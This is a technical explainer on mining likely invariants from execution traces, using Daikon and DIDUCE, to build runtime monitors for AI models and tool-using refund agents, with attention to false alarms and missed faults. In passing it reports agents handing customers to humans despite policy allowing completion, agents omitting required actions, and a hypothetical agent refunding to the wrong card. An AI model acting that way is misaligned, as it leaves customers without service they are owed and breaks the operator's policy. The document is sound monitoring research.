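# Mining runtime specifications for AI models from execution traces, and controlling false positives

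## Mined invariants as specifications for AI models

Dynamic invariant detection is a software engineering technique that derives rules about a program from records of its runs. A tool records the values the program computes, tests many possible rules against them, and reports the rules that held in every recorded run. Daikon is the most widely used tool of this kind, and Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) presented a prototype of it in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*. Programmers have since used Daikon's output to document code, generate tests and find bugs.

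A company that deploys an AI model usually has many records of what the model did but almost no precise statement of what it should do. If the same technique could turn those records into rules, software could check every new prediction or action against them. Whether this works depends mostly on how often the checks raise false alarms and whether rules that describe past behaviour also describe correct behaviour.

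### A small program and a refund agent

The 2001 paper contains a very short example, a function in the language C named `inc`. It receives the address of a stored number and a second number, `y`. It adds `y` to the stored number and returns the result. Here are the first four records that the paper prints, without the memory addresses:

| Stored number before | `y` | Stored number after | Returned value |
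|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 13 | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Each row comes from one run, or execution, of the observed system. The tool recorded the values at a program point, a fixed place in the program such as a function's entry or exit. Together, the rows form a trace, a record of the values or events observed while a system runs.

An invariant is a property that always holds at a given program point. In this trace, the returned value equals the stored number after the call, which follows from the code. The trace also fits the rules "`y` is 1" and "the stored number grows by 1", but only because every caller happened to pass 1. A call that passes 5 breaks both rules even though the function works correctly. For this reason, "likely invariants" is the term used in the Daikon literature for properties that no observed run violated and that passed the tool's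 filters.

A specification states what a system should do, so that someone can judge a run against it. For `inc`, the specification would be that the stored number increases by `y`. A monitor is software that checks each run against a specification and raises an alarm on a violation. Computer scientists call this runtime verification. In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) points out that it works even for a black box, a system that one can observe only through its executions. This matters a good deal for neural networks.

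*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) includes a full trace of a customer-support agent, a language model that can call a shop's software tools to do things like look up an order or issue a refund. A simulated customer wants to return a tablet and have $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The agent finds the customer's profile, reads four orders and proposes the refund to the Mastercard. A hand-written check blocks the call because the customer paid by gift card, and the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. The customer complains but accepts the gift card, and the refund goes through.

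Here one run is the whole conversation, and the trace consists of the messages and the tool calls with their arguments and results. A natural program point is just before the agent sends a refund call, when software can record the order's status, the amount, the destination and the original payment method. *Soteria* (2026), a system for enforcing rules on agents, uses a monitor that checks each tool call before the agent sends it. The monitor keeps a list of the calls made so far, adds the proposed call as a tentative last entry, and blocks the call if the extended list breaks a rule. After a permitted call returns, the monitor adds the result to the list and tests the rules that depend on that result.

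### Why models rarely come with a specification

Ordinary programs seldom have a formal specification either. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) says this is because writing one is tedious and difficult. But the programmer who wrote `inc` did at least write down the computation, whereas nobody writes down a neural network's, because training fits its mapping from inputs to outputs to many examples. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) argues that learning systems are hard to specify, and that this makes it harder to catch bugs before deployment.

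Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, distinguish between describing what a task should accomplish and describing how to verify the result. Both are clear for the task "solve x³ − x = 0", since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation, but they are often missing from a customer's question to a chatbot. In one of their examples, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about whether a ticket could be refunded, and the airline eventually had to honour what the chatbot had promised.

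A shop with a refund agent does have a policy. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for support agents, includes one about a page long. Under it, for example, the agent must authenticate the customer first, and must list the details of a return and get an explicit yes. But the policy is written for people to read, and a monitor needs conditions that a computer can evaluate. Automatic translation is unreliable so far. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. This is only one benchmark, and the survey gives most of its main claims its lowest grade of certainty. People can write the conditions by hand where the domain is well-defined. Uddin and colleagues wrote 28 for three domains (airline, retail and telecom) and none for their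 fourth, telehealth.

Many models have no policy document. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that when practitioners cannot observe the right answer, they fall back on domain knowledge. Some of this knowledge is written down as assertions, and some exists only in the judgement of the people who look at the outputs.

Mining looks attractive because the data it needs often already exists. An operator who logs tool calls has traces and can mine them without access to the model's weights. The miner doesn't need a conventional program either. Daikon also reads spreadsheets and other tabular records, so it could mine a table of refunds. The resulting rules are short enough for a person to read and strike out one by one, which isn't possible with a second neural network trained to spot odd behaviour. The operator can also mine again when the system changes.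 Some early evidence suggests that agents are regular enough for this approach. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact diagrams of which step follows which, using only positive examples, and uses them, among other things, as a monitor that stops failing runs early.

### From traces to a monitor in five steps

The procedure is the same for `inc` and for the refund agent, apart from what goes into the trace.

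1. **Record.** Software around the system writes down chosen values at each program point. This choice limits everything afterwards: if the log omits the original payment method, no rule can mention it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the value of monitoring agents depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.
2. **Propose.** The miner takes templates, fixed forms such as "x equals y" or "x is at most c", and fills them with the recorded variables. Each filled template is a candidate invariant. A language model can propose candidates instead, as in a recent tool named Oca.
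3. **Discard.** The miner tests every candidate against the trace and drops it at the first violation.
4. **Filter.** Many survivors are coincidences, or follow from other survivors. The miner removes what it can, sometimes with the help of held-out traces, which are traces that it kept out of the earlier steps. What remains are the likely invariants.
5. **Monitor.** Software checks each new run against the likely invariants and raises an alarm when one fails.

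Suppose a shop mines invariants from a few thousand past refunds. The results might include "the amount is at most the order total", "the order's status is delivered", "the currency is US dollars" and "the amount is at most 989.70". The shop would probably want to enforce the rule about the order total, but the $989.70 ceiling is just the largest refund so far.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

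Researchers use "false positive" for two different things in this field, and their figures are not comparable.

In one usage, a false positive is a spurious invariant: a likely invariant that held in the observed runs but is not a property of correct behaviour. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) counts false positives this way. In its experiment, reviewers read the source code behind 50 rules from Daikon and 50 from Oca, without knowing which tool had produced which, and judged 38 of the Daikon rules and 9 of the Oca rules to be spurious. The experiment did not measure how often those rules would raise alarms in operation.

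In the other usage, the term refers to a false alarm, which is a violation that the monitor reports on a run whose behaviour was acceptable. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, measure false alarms for TrainCheck, a tool that mines rules from programs that train neural networks. They collected 63 training programs without known bugs, mined rules from some and checked the others against those rules. The false positive rate stayed below 2% when they mined from five or six programs.

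Spurious invariants cause many false alarms. When Jiang and colleagues checked a faulty training job, 52 of the 100 violations they got pointed to the fault. The others included violations of rules that contained a constant taken from the example program, such as `dropout_rate == 0.5`, and of rules that required a mathematical function the new model did not use.

Still, spurious rules and false alarms can occur separately. "The currency is US dollars" is spurious, since nothing in the shop's policy requires it, but it will raise no alarm as long as the shop sells only in the United States. Now suppose the miner finds that the customer confirmed before every refund. The policy in *τ-bench* requires this, so the rule is sound. But suppose the software that fills in the "confirmed" field looks for the word "yes", and a customer replies "sure, go ahead". The software sets the field to false,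 and the monitor raises an alarm over a proper refund. Deleting the rule would be the wrong fix, because the mistake is in the recording.

A monitor can raise many false alarms even when only a small share of its rules are spurious. One spurious rule at a frequently executed program point can trigger an alarm on every run, while hundreds of others are never violated.

The opposite error is a missed fault, a faulty run that violates no invariant. The customer in the trace above had received two tablets and wanted to return the more expensive one. If the agent had returned the cheaper one and refunded its correct price to the gift card, all the rules about amount, status and destination would have held. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a rule about refund calls does not apply when the agent makes no refund call. Uddin and colleagues found that 70.3% of the failures that remained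 with their hand-written checks in place were required actions that the agent never took. An operator can always silence false alarms by deleting rules, but will then miss more faults.

### Observed and intended behaviour

None of the first four steps refers to what the system should do. Ernst and colleagues wrote in 2007 that a specification mined from traces reflects the program's goal, but also its particular implementation and the inputs it happened to receive. In their example, Daikon reported that no element of a stack, a simple data structure, was ever null (empty). It reported this because the tests had never put a null on the stack, not because the stack required it.

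A reviewer can often tell these apart by reading a program's source code, but a model's weights can't be read this way. A model can also be consistently wrong, which is worse than an unrepresentative set of tests. If the refund agent lacked the hand-written check and paid out to whichever card the customer named, the miner would report "the destination is the one that the customer asked for". Neither more traces of the same agent nor a test for coincidence would remove this rule, because the agent does follow it. A monitor with this rule would pass every refund that breaks the policy and raise an alarm the first time the agent correctly insisted on the gift card.

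The harm an error does to the mined rules depends on how often it occurs. If the agent always makes the error, it becomes a rule. If the agent makes it only sometimes, the strict discarding in step three removes both the correct rule and the erroneous one, leaving the monitor with neither to check. The correct rule can survive only if the error is absent from the traces. Arvan and colleagues give an example of this favourable case in ordinary software. A statistics routine had a rounding bug that could make a sum of squares slightly negative. The runs used for mining never triggered the bug, so both Daikon and Oca inferred from the faulty program that the result is at least zero. The input that triggered the bug then violated this rule.

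Language model agents will often succeed at a task only some of the time. In the retail tasks of Uddin and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 with an ordinary prompt succeeded in 57.5% of trials, but in all four trials on only 24.6% of tasks. Some of the errors they describe are habits. Agents tended to hand the customer over to a human when they met a payment restriction, even where the policy gave them a way to finish the task. A miner treats such a habit like any other regularity. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) makes the general point that some behaviour is anomalous only relative to the task's intent, a specification or a safety requirement.

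So evidence of what was intended has to come from outside the traces. An operator can restrict mining to runs that someone has judged to be good, have a person approve each rule, or compare the rules with a written policy. All of these require some of the labour that mining was meant to save, so in practice it matters how much labour mining still saves.

### Kinds of evidence

Most experience with mined invariants comes from ordinary programs, where researchers can read the source code to decide whether a rule is spurious and can compare a faulty version with its repair. The results apply to models only by analogy. Experiments on training runs are somewhat more relevant, but they monitor the software that trains a model, and a flawless training run can still produce a model that gives bad answers.

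Neural network classifiers allow a direct test on a model's own behaviour. Labelled data show which predictions are wrong, so an experimenter can count both false alarms and missed faults. Experiments with language model agents are closest to the refund case. They use a benchmark to check whether each task succeeded, usually with simulated customers and a fixed policy. Only observation of systems in use covers real customers and changes over months, but people rarely label the runs that raised no alarm, so the number of missed faults is largely unknown.

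## How Daikon infers and filters invariants

Daikon's instrumenter adds code to a program to record a trace as it runs, and its inference engine looks for rules in that trace. Ernst and colleagues described both in 2001. The current tool keeps most of that design, but its engine is more efficient and some defaults are different.

### Recording the values

The instrumenter reads the program's source code, works out which variables are visible at each program point, and inserts code that writes their values to a file. The program points are usually the entry and exit of each procedure (a named piece of code such as `inc`), and sometimes the head of a loop, where each repetition starts. At an exit, Daikon also has the values from the matching entry, which it needs to find that `inc` increases the stored number by 1.

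A C program may reserve space for 100 numbers and use only the first ten, leaving old data in the other 90. The instrumenter therefore tracks the smallest and largest positions the program has used and records only the values in that range. It also marks whether the program has assigned each variable since the last visit to the same program point. The statistics below use this mark.

The 2001 prototype accepted only numbers and lists of numbers, so the instrumenter had to convert everything else. An order with a price and a quantity would become two variables, and a list of orders would become two parallel lists.

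### Templates and derived variables

Daikon's templates for numbers cover one, two or three variables at a time, and there are others for lists. These are the main ones from the 2001 paper, with rules they could produce for the refund agent:

| Variables | Templates | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| One number | constant; one of a few values; within limits; never 0; fixed remainder after division | the number of refund destinations is 1 |
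| Two numbers | y = ax + b; equal, unequal, smaller or larger; one is a function of the other, such as its absolute value | the amount is at most the order total |
| Three numbers | z = ax + by + c; one is a function of the other two, such as their product or maximum | the amount is the price plus the shipping fee |
| One list | sorted; all elements within limits | every price is at least 0 |
| Two lists | one is part of the other, or its reverse | the returned items are part of the order |
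| A list and a number | the number is in the list | the refunded item is in the order |

The engine fills each template with every suitable variable, pair or triple. If a template contains constants, the engine computes them from samples, each of which is the set of values from one visit to a program point. For z = ax + by + c, three independent samples fix a, b and c, and any later sample that doesn't fit the equation refutes it. For the remainder template, the engine takes the greatest common divisor of the differences between the observed values. For the values 4, 10 and 22, the differences are 6 and 12, so the candidate is "x leaves remainder 4 when divided by 6".

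Most candidate invariants fail within a few samples, and Daikon never tests them again, so its running time depends largely on how many survive. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants* (Ernst, 2000) describes the method as complete for the properties it checks but not sound. Daikon finds every rule that fits a template and held throughout the trace, but a rule that held for 10,000 executions can still fail on the next.

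Many useful rules concern quantities that no variable holds. Daikon therefore adds derived variables, which it computes from the recorded ones: the length of a list, its first and last elements, its sum, its minimum and maximum, the element at position i, the part of the list up to position i, and the number of calls so far. Daikon treats them like any other variable, so it can find "i is less than the length of the list" without a special template for lengths. It adds them in stages and uses the invariants it has already found to skip pointless ones. For example, if j is at least as large as the length of the list, Daikon skips the element at position j because there isn't one. It stops deriving variables after a fixed number of rounds.

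Derived variables make the search much larger. In `replace`, a 563-line C program that Ernst and colleagues used for several experiments, an average program point had 6 original variables and 65 derived ones. Those 71 variables form 2,485 pairs and 57,155 triples, and each may fit several templates.

Some rules hold only under a precondition, which says when an invariant applies. For example, the refund agent might have to refund to a gift card if the customer paid with one, but not otherwise. To look for such rules, Daikon splits the samples into two groups, mines each group separately and combines the results. According to the 2007 description by Ernst and colleagues, it has a few built-in ways to split, such as by whether a procedure returned true or false, and it can read further conditions from a file. A person or another program has to supply these further conditions. If the payment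 method isn't among them, Daikon may miss the gift card rule.

### The array-sum program

The 2001 paper begins with a program from David Gries's textbook *The Science of Programming*. It takes an array `B` (a list of numbers) and its length `N`, and adds up the elements one by one in the variable `S`. Gries derived his programs from written specifications, so Ernst and colleagues could compare the mined rules with what he had intended. The specification for this program requires `N` to be at least 0 at the entry. Its postcondition, the requirement at the exit, is that `S` equals the sum of the array.

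They ran the program on 100 random arrays. Each had 7 to 13 elements, and each element was a random whole number from −100 to 100. Daikon's output included these rules:

- At the exit, `S` equals the sum of `B`.
- `N` equals the length of `B`.
- `N` is between 7 and 13.
- All elements of `B` are at least −100.
- `N` is not equal to the last element of `B`.

The rule about `S` is Gries's postcondition, which Daikon could express only because it had derived the sum of `B` as a variable. The rule that `N` equals the length of `B` is also essential to the program, but Gries left it out of his specification.

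The limits of 7 and 13 describe only the test suite. The program could also add up 20 numbers, and a monitor that enforced the rule would then raise a false alarm. The limit of −100 also comes from the test suite. The last rule compares `N`, which is a length, with the last element, which is an arbitrary number. That comparison is meaningless, and the rule held only because the two happened never to match. Even this tiny example therefore produces two kinds of spurious invariant, facts about the inputs and coincidences. Daikon's statistics are designed to remove the coincidences.

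### The coincidence test

When there are few samples, many candidate invariants hold in all of them by chance. Daikon uses a coincidence test to calculate the probability that a candidate would hold if the values were random, and reports the candidate only if this probability is below a limit.

Suppose the shop also handles exchanges, and let x be the price of the new item minus the price of the returned one, in whole dollars. In the recorded exchanges x ranges from −50 to 49 but is never 0. Should Daikon report "x is not 0"? It assumes that x is equally likely to take any of the r values in its range, which here gives r = 100. A single sample then misses 0 with probability 1 − 1/r. If the samples are independent, the probability that all s of them miss 0 is

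(1 − 1/r)^s

With r = 100 and a limit of 0.01, the probability first falls below the limit at s = 459, and Daikon then reports the rule. The required number of samples grows almost in proportion to the range, from 44 for r = 10 to 4,603 for r = 1,000.

Each template has its own calculation, though the tests for "x is not equal to y" and for remainders resemble the one above. For "a is less than b", the Daikon user manual gives a simpler formula, in which each sample has an even chance of satisfying the rule. The probability of a coincidence after n samples is then 1/2^n, which falls below 0.01 at the seventh sample. So "a is less than b" can appear after seven refunds, while "x is not 0" may need hundreds. These calculations don't carry over well to continuous values such as a classifier's probabilities, which almost never equal any exact number.

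Ernst and colleagues warn that the limit helps decide whether a rule is worth showing to a programmer, but does not measure how likely the rule is to hold for all possible inputs. In the exchange example, suppose swaps between items of equal price are allowed but rare, about one in 1,000. The test assumes that x is 0 in one exchange out of 100, so after 459 exchanges without a 0, it concludes that the absence is unlikely to be chance. But the probability of seeing no equal-price swap in 459 exchanges is about 63%. Daikon would report "x is not 0", and the first equal-price swap would set off a false alarm.

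The number of spurious invariants also depends on how many candidates Daikon tests. If a million meaningless candidates each had a chance of just under 1% of surviving, Daikon would report nearly 10,000 of them. Ernst and colleagues used a limit of 0.01 partly because they wanted to show some spurious invariants, and they recommend a much smaller one for real use. A stricter limit requires more samples, but the increase is fairly easy to meet when traces are plentiful. In the example with r = 100, lowering the limit from 0.01 to one in a million raises the required number of samples from 459 to 1,375.

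The default has nevertheless not changed. The manual for version 5.8.22 lists a confidence limit of 0.99, which is the same as a probability limit of 0.01. An operator who mines a wide table of logged values with the default settings is therefore using the limit from the demonstration.

### Range limits and repeated values

Any set of observed values has a maximum, so the maximum alone is not evidence of a real limit. Daikon therefore checks how often values near the maximum occur. It reports a limit if those values are about as common as expected, or if the maximum itself is much more common than expected, as would happen if larger values were clipped to it.

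Suppose the shop's refunds become gradually rarer as the amounts increase, and the largest is a single payment of $989.70. Neither pattern is present, so Daikon should not report $989.70 as a limit, although a simpler miner would. If the shop's software reduced every refund above $500 to exactly $500, refunds would cluster at that amount and Daikon could report it as the limit.

The lengths of the random arrays fit the first pattern. Each length from 7 to 13 appeared about 14 times in 100 runs, and no array was shorter or longer. The test correctly rejects chance as the explanation, because the generator only produced lengths in that range. More arrays from the same generator would strengthen the evidence for these limits, even though they come from the generator and not the program.

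The rule disappeared when Ernst and colleagues repeated the experiment with lengths and elements drawn from exponential distributions, which have no sharp upper cutoff. The output was then almost exactly Gries's specification. An operator who mines a refund agent's traces can't resample the customers this way, but can check whether a reported limit matches something in how the traces were collected, such as a sale that lasted one month.

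The range test can also be wrong when the data are sparse. With the first 100 arrays, it found the lower limit of −100 for the elements at the program's entry but missed the upper limit of 100. On a second run it found both. In `replace`, it reported a range of 0 to 92 for a variable `i` after 1,000 test cases. After 3,000, it reported 0 to 99, which makes more sense because `i` marks a position in an array of length 100. A monitor built from the first range would have raised false alarms for positions 93 to 99.

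All these calculations assume that each sample is new information, which is false at the head of a loop. Of the 1,307 records in the array-sum trace, 100 come from the entry, 100 from the exit and 1,107 from the loop head. The array doesn't change while the loop runs, so those 1,107 records contain only 100 different arrays. This affects meaningless rules such as "`N` is not equal to the last element". If the last element is equally likely to be any of the 201 integers from −100 to 100, the probability that the two never match is about 0.61 for 100 samples, far too high for Daikon to report the rule. For 1,107 samples it is about 0.004, which is below the limit, so the rule appeared at the loop head but not at the entry or exit.

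Ernst and colleagues fixed this with the mark that shows whether the program has assigned a variable since the last visit. The improved version counts a value again only after a new assignment, which removed all the extra rules at the loop head. The refund agent has the same problem. If it makes 20 tool calls in a conversation and the logger writes the customer's payment method each time, 25 conversations produce 500 samples but only 25 independent observations. A miner that counts all 500 will assign far too much confidence to the rules it infers. An instrumenter has no assignment to observe here, so the operator has to count conversations or mark the repeats in the log.

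Current versions of Daikon also filter range limits by value, and by default report only those between −1 and 2. They can therefore report "the amount is at least 0", but not the spurious limits of 7 and 13 or a genuine ceiling of $500. According to the manual, sums of lists, remainders and most functions of three variables are off by default, although linear equations in three variables are on. With these settings, Daikon would not rediscover Gries's postcondition, because it would never derive the sum of `B`. A user can turn on any of the disabled options, but has to suspect in advance that such a rule might exist.

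### Implied, equal and unrelated variables

Daikon leaves out rules that are implied by other rules it prints. For example, if it prints "x is greater than 0", it omits "x is at least 0". It has built-in checks for most such implications, and an optional theorem prover called Simplify can find more, though slowly. When several variables are always equal, Daikon chooses one to represent the group. If a, b and c are equal, it prints "a = b" and "a = c" and states all further rules for a alone.

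Omitting redundant rules loses no information as long as the user keeps every printed rule. But in the procedure for a monitor, a person is supposed to delete the spurious rules, and each deletion may also remove rules that Daikon didn't print because the deleted rule implied them. In the array-sum program, Gries required `N` to be at least 0, but Daikon printed only "`N` is between 7 and 13", which implies it. A reviewer who rightly deletes the range also loses the valid requirement. Similarly, if every customer in the traces returned a whole order, Daikon could print "items returned = items ordered" and suppress "items returned is at most items ordered". The shop would delete the equality because it allows partial returns, and would then have no rule against refunding more items than the customer bought. The remedy is to print the redundant rules too, or to mine again without the deleted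 rule.

Unrelated variables need a different filter. The 2007 paper gives the example of a temperature and a number of seconds since 1970. The temperature is always smaller, but nobody needs a rule about it. The coincidence test wouldn't remove this rule because the pattern isn't due to chance. A refund table could similarly yield "days since delivery is less than the amount in dollars" because most returns are quick and most items cost more than $30, but the first cheap item returned late would violate that rule.

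Daikon comes with tools that analyse a program and group its variables into abstract types, so that the engine compares only variables of the same type. These tools don't work on a table of logged refunds, because there is no program to analyse. However, Daikon's input format also lets whoever prepares the table declare which variables can sensibly be compared, for example by putting dollars in one group and days in another. This takes a few minutes for a table with 20 columns and rules out many spurious rules before the engine tests anything.

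### Testing fewer candidates

Testing every candidate separately against each sample becomes too slow for large programs. Perkins and Ernst published a faster method in 2004, and Ernst and colleagues wrote in 2007 that its optimisations together cut the number of invariants to check by 99%.

The method uses redundancy during the search as well as in the output. Suppose the refund amount has equalled the order total in every sample so far. The engine then tests candidates for the total only. When the first partial refund arrives, the equality fails, and the engine creates separate candidates for the amount. It doesn't have to reread the earlier samples, because the two variables were equal in all of them and any rule that survived for the total would also have survived for the amount. The engine can also now test "the amount is at most the total", which was true but redundant while the two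 were equal.

Three other shortcuts follow the same logic. If a variable has always been 5, the engine does not need to test whether it is odd or at least 5. If every sample at one program point also appears at a second, any rule that holds at the second must also hold at the first. More generally, the engine postpones any candidate that other surviving candidates imply, and tests it only if one of those fails.

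These algorithms are incremental, handling each sample as it arrives, so the program can pass its values directly to the engine without saving a trace to disk. The 2001 prototype stored every set of values, and it ran out of memory at one program point in `replace` when given more than 3,500 test cases.

The faster search does not change the statistical problem. With different data, the engine could have reported candidates that it never explicitly tested, so a user who chooses a stricter limit should count all possible candidates, not just the ones the engine tested.

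### Recording only some executions

Recording can be slow too. In the 2001 experiments, it made small, computation-heavy programs more than ten times slower, mostly because of the time spent writing files. The usual remedy is trace sampling, which records only some executions. For Java programs, Daikon has an option that records every execution of a program point up to a chosen count, then 10% of executions, then 1%, and so on. This keeps all samples from rarely used program points, but it can easily miss a violation that first appears late in a long run.

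Sampling harms mining in two ways. False candidates are more likely to survive because the recorder may skip the executions that violate them, and true ones may have too few samples left to pass the coincidence test. Suppose a shop has 4,000 refunds and records 10% of them. If one refund in 1,000 violates a candidate, that candidate has about a 2% chance of surviving the full trace but about a 67% chance of surviving the 400 recorded refunds. A true rule of the form "x is not 0", with r = 100, needs 459 samples, so Daikon will leave it out when only 400 are recorded. Sampling can therefore make the mined set both smaller and less accurate, as can a test suite that is too small.

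Agents add a third difficulty if the recorder skips individual events. For example, if it drops the call that authenticated the customer but keeps the refund, the trace contains a refund without authentication, and a miner that infers ordering rules will discard a rule the agent obeyed. Sampling whole conversations avoids this.

Sampling suits bug isolation better than invariant inference. *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling*, by Liblit, Aiken and colleagues, proposed collecting small amounts of information from many users' executions to keep the overhead for each user low. Their tool counts how often simple properties hold and looks for those that correlate with failures. Missing a few executions changes these counts only slightly, whereas missing one violation can change whether Daikon reports an invariant. However, *Property-Aware Program Sampling* (Narayanappa, Bansal and Rajan,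 2010) notes that techniques based on statistical sampling reduce overhead but often cover the program poorly.

A refund agent takes far less time to write a record than to generate a reply, so sampling would save little time. Storage costs or privacy rules may still force an operator to sample. In that case, it makes sense to keep every unusual conversation and only some of the routine ones, provided the miner doesn't treat this sample as representative when it applies the coincidence test.

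The choice of tests also affects how much support a rule gets. Ernst points out that an efficient test suite, which runs each statement as few times as possible, is bad for mining because generalising requires repeated executions. Agent traces from a benchmark with one task of each type would have the same weakness.

### Relaxing rules while the program runs

Daikon finishes mining before anyone uses its rules for monitoring. The Daikon manual describes two other tools that then check for violations. InvariantChecker compares the mined rules with additional trace files and lists the violations, so an operator can run it on held-out traces to find rules that fail on new data. The other tool inserts the checks into a Java program. When a rule fails, the program adds the violation to a list and continues running, and the user has to write the code that reacts to it. Neither tool changes the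 failed rule, so it can fail again on the next run.

DIDUCE, which Hangal and Lam presented in 2002, combines mining and checking. As Ernst and colleagues describe it, the tool runs alongside a Java program and uses only one kind of rule, which records the values each bit of a number has taken so far. At each program point, it applies this rule to a variable's current value, its previous value and the difference between them. When a bit takes a new value, DIDUCE prints a message and relaxes the rule to allow that value.

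In binary, 5 is 101 and 7 is 111. After these two numbers, DIDUCE's rule allows either value for the middle bit but only 1 for the other two. If the next number is 4, or 100, the last bit is new. DIDUCE prints a message, and from then on a number no longer triggers one just for being even. The rules are coarse. Once a shop has paid many different refunds of up to $989, each of the ten lowest bits will probably have been both 0 and 1, so a refund of $1,023 triggers no message, while one of $1,024 does.

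Relaxation limits the number of false alarms DIDUCE can raise, a limit that Daikon's fixed rules lack. Each bit can trigger a message only once, so a 32-bit number can cause at most 32 messages for each of the three values that DIDUCE tracks at a program point.

Because DIDUCE relaxes a rule after each violation, it also comes to accept faults. If a refund agent starts paying the wrong kind of card, and the log encodes card types as numbers, the first such payment may trigger a message. Later ones will pass because the rule now includes the faulty value. This matters less in debugging, where a programmer looks for messages that appear in failing runs or shortly before an error. DIDUCE helped explain several known errors in this way and revealed two new ones. For a deployed agent, an operator could have a person judge each violation and relax the rule only if the run was acceptable. The monitor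 would then keep its rule against the wrong card, but each alarm would require a human decision.

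## Choosing what to record from a model

Ernst and colleagues built Daikon's templates around program variables such as counts, lengths and positions in a list. A model's inputs and outputs are very different. An image classifier takes in thousands of brightness values and returns probabilities, and a language model takes in and returns text. An operator can log all of this, but Daikon's templates and statistics work badly on it, so it is usually best to record something simpler.

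### Fine-grained and clustered values

The coincidence test assumes that a variable takes one of r equally likely values. To report "x is not 0" at a limit of 0.01, it needs about 4.6 × r samples, which is practical when x is a price difference in whole dollars. But a pixel with 8 bits each for red, green and blue can take 2^24 values, or about 16.8 million. Daikon would need about 77 million images to report that a given pixel is never black. For a continuous variable, r is infinite, so the probability (1 − 1/r)^s is 1 for any number of samples s, and the test never passes.

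This rejection is reasonable, since the absence of 0 from the samples is weak evidence that such a variable is never 0. Other templates still work. The template "a is less than b" passes after seven samples whatever the range, and some experiments on classifiers show that linear constraints also suit continuous data.

The assumption of equally likely values causes a different problem, because the probabilities a language model computes are unevenly spread. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for each possible next token. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) recorded the ten most likely tokens at each step and found that about 90% of their probabilities were between 0 and 0.1.

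Suppose a log rounds such probabilities to two decimals, which gives 101 possible values, and that 60% of the logged values are 0.00 and one in 5,000 is 0.50. The coincidence test requires 463 samples before it accepts either "never 0.00" or "never equal to the threshold of 0.50". That is far more than the 0.00 rule needs, because even six samples without a 0.00 would be very unlikely by chance (0.4%). But it is far too few for the 0.50 rule. There is about a 91% chance that 463 samples contain no 0.50, so Daikon would probably report a rule that the next few thousand values will break.

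Clustering also causes false positives in the range test, which treats many values at the maximum as a sign of clipping. If a classifier's rounded confidence is usually 0.99 and never higher in the traces, the test will wrongly report 0.99 as an upper limit.

### Pixels and tokens as variables

A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image has 784 variables and 306,936 pairs of variables. Ernst and colleagues found that Daikon's running time grows with the square of the number of variables at a program point, so this image would take about 120 times as long as an average point in `replace`, which has 71 variables. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 variables and more than 11 billion pairs.

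The bigger problem is that rules about individual pixels have no useful meaning. In pictures of centred handwritten digits, the corners are always black, so a miner would report that many pixels are 0 and equal to one another. A digit written off-centre breaks these rules even if the classifier labels it correctly. Declaring which variables are comparable helped with dollars and days, but it doesn't help here because every pixel is a brightness.

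Text is worse because the 17th token of a customer's message may be "refund" in one conversation and "the" in the next. Software stores each token as its position in a vocabulary list, so a rule like "token 17 is less than token 40" compares two arbitrary list positions.

### Numerical noise

Exact equalities between a model's outputs are fragile even at a temperature of zero. At that setting a language model always picks the token with the highest score, yet the same prompt can produce different text. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions slightly changes a sum. Servers process several users' prompts in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. The output therefore depends partly on what other users are sending at the same time.

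Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small language model on the same sequences one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. Repeating the single-sequence runs changed none. Small differences matter more over a whole answer, because one different token affects everything after it. On a set of maths problems, 53.8% of answers differed in at least one token between the two batch sizes, and special training reduced this only to 38.1%.

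A miner could also infer an exact equality that holds only in the traces it was given. In the same study, sequences of 512 tokens showed no numerical differences at any batch size tested, but with 384 tokens and batches of 8 or 16, about 54% of steps showed a difference. Traces containing only the longer sequences would support the rule "the same prompt gives the same scores", which is false for the model in general.

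The usual remedy is to compare numbers with a tolerance. By default, Daikon treats two decimal numbers as equal if they differ by at most 0.01%, according to its manual. This tolerance is too small for bfloat16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run language models. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so even the smallest possible difference would break an equality.

A single larger tolerance doesn't solve the problem for probabilities. A model turns its scores z into probabilities with the softmax function:

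p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

If one score changes by a small amount d, its probability p changes by about p(1 − p)d. With d = 0.0625, the smallest change that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty observed in bfloat16, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.016 and one of 0.99 by about 0.0006. Over 50 repeated runs on four types of chip, Fu and colleagues found significant variation in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much less near 0 and 1. An operator who needs to check whether probabilities are equal should run the same inputs repeatedly and set the tolerance from the observed spread.

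Recording the chosen label or token is often easier than recording its probability. All 62 changed tokens in the batch experiment came from the 4.3% of steps where the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart, so noise affects the choice only when the top scores are nearly tied.

### Properties that hold 98% of the time

Many deployed models also choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many responses. Suppose a refund agent gives the order number in 98% of its replies. Daikon drops a candidate invariant at the first violation, so this property has a 13% chance of surviving 100 runs and almost no chance of surviving 1,000. A miner given a small trace may therefore report the property as an invariant, and the monitor will raise an alarm on 2% of runs. If the trace is large, the miner will almost certainly drop the property, and its output won't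 show that the agent usually gives the order number.

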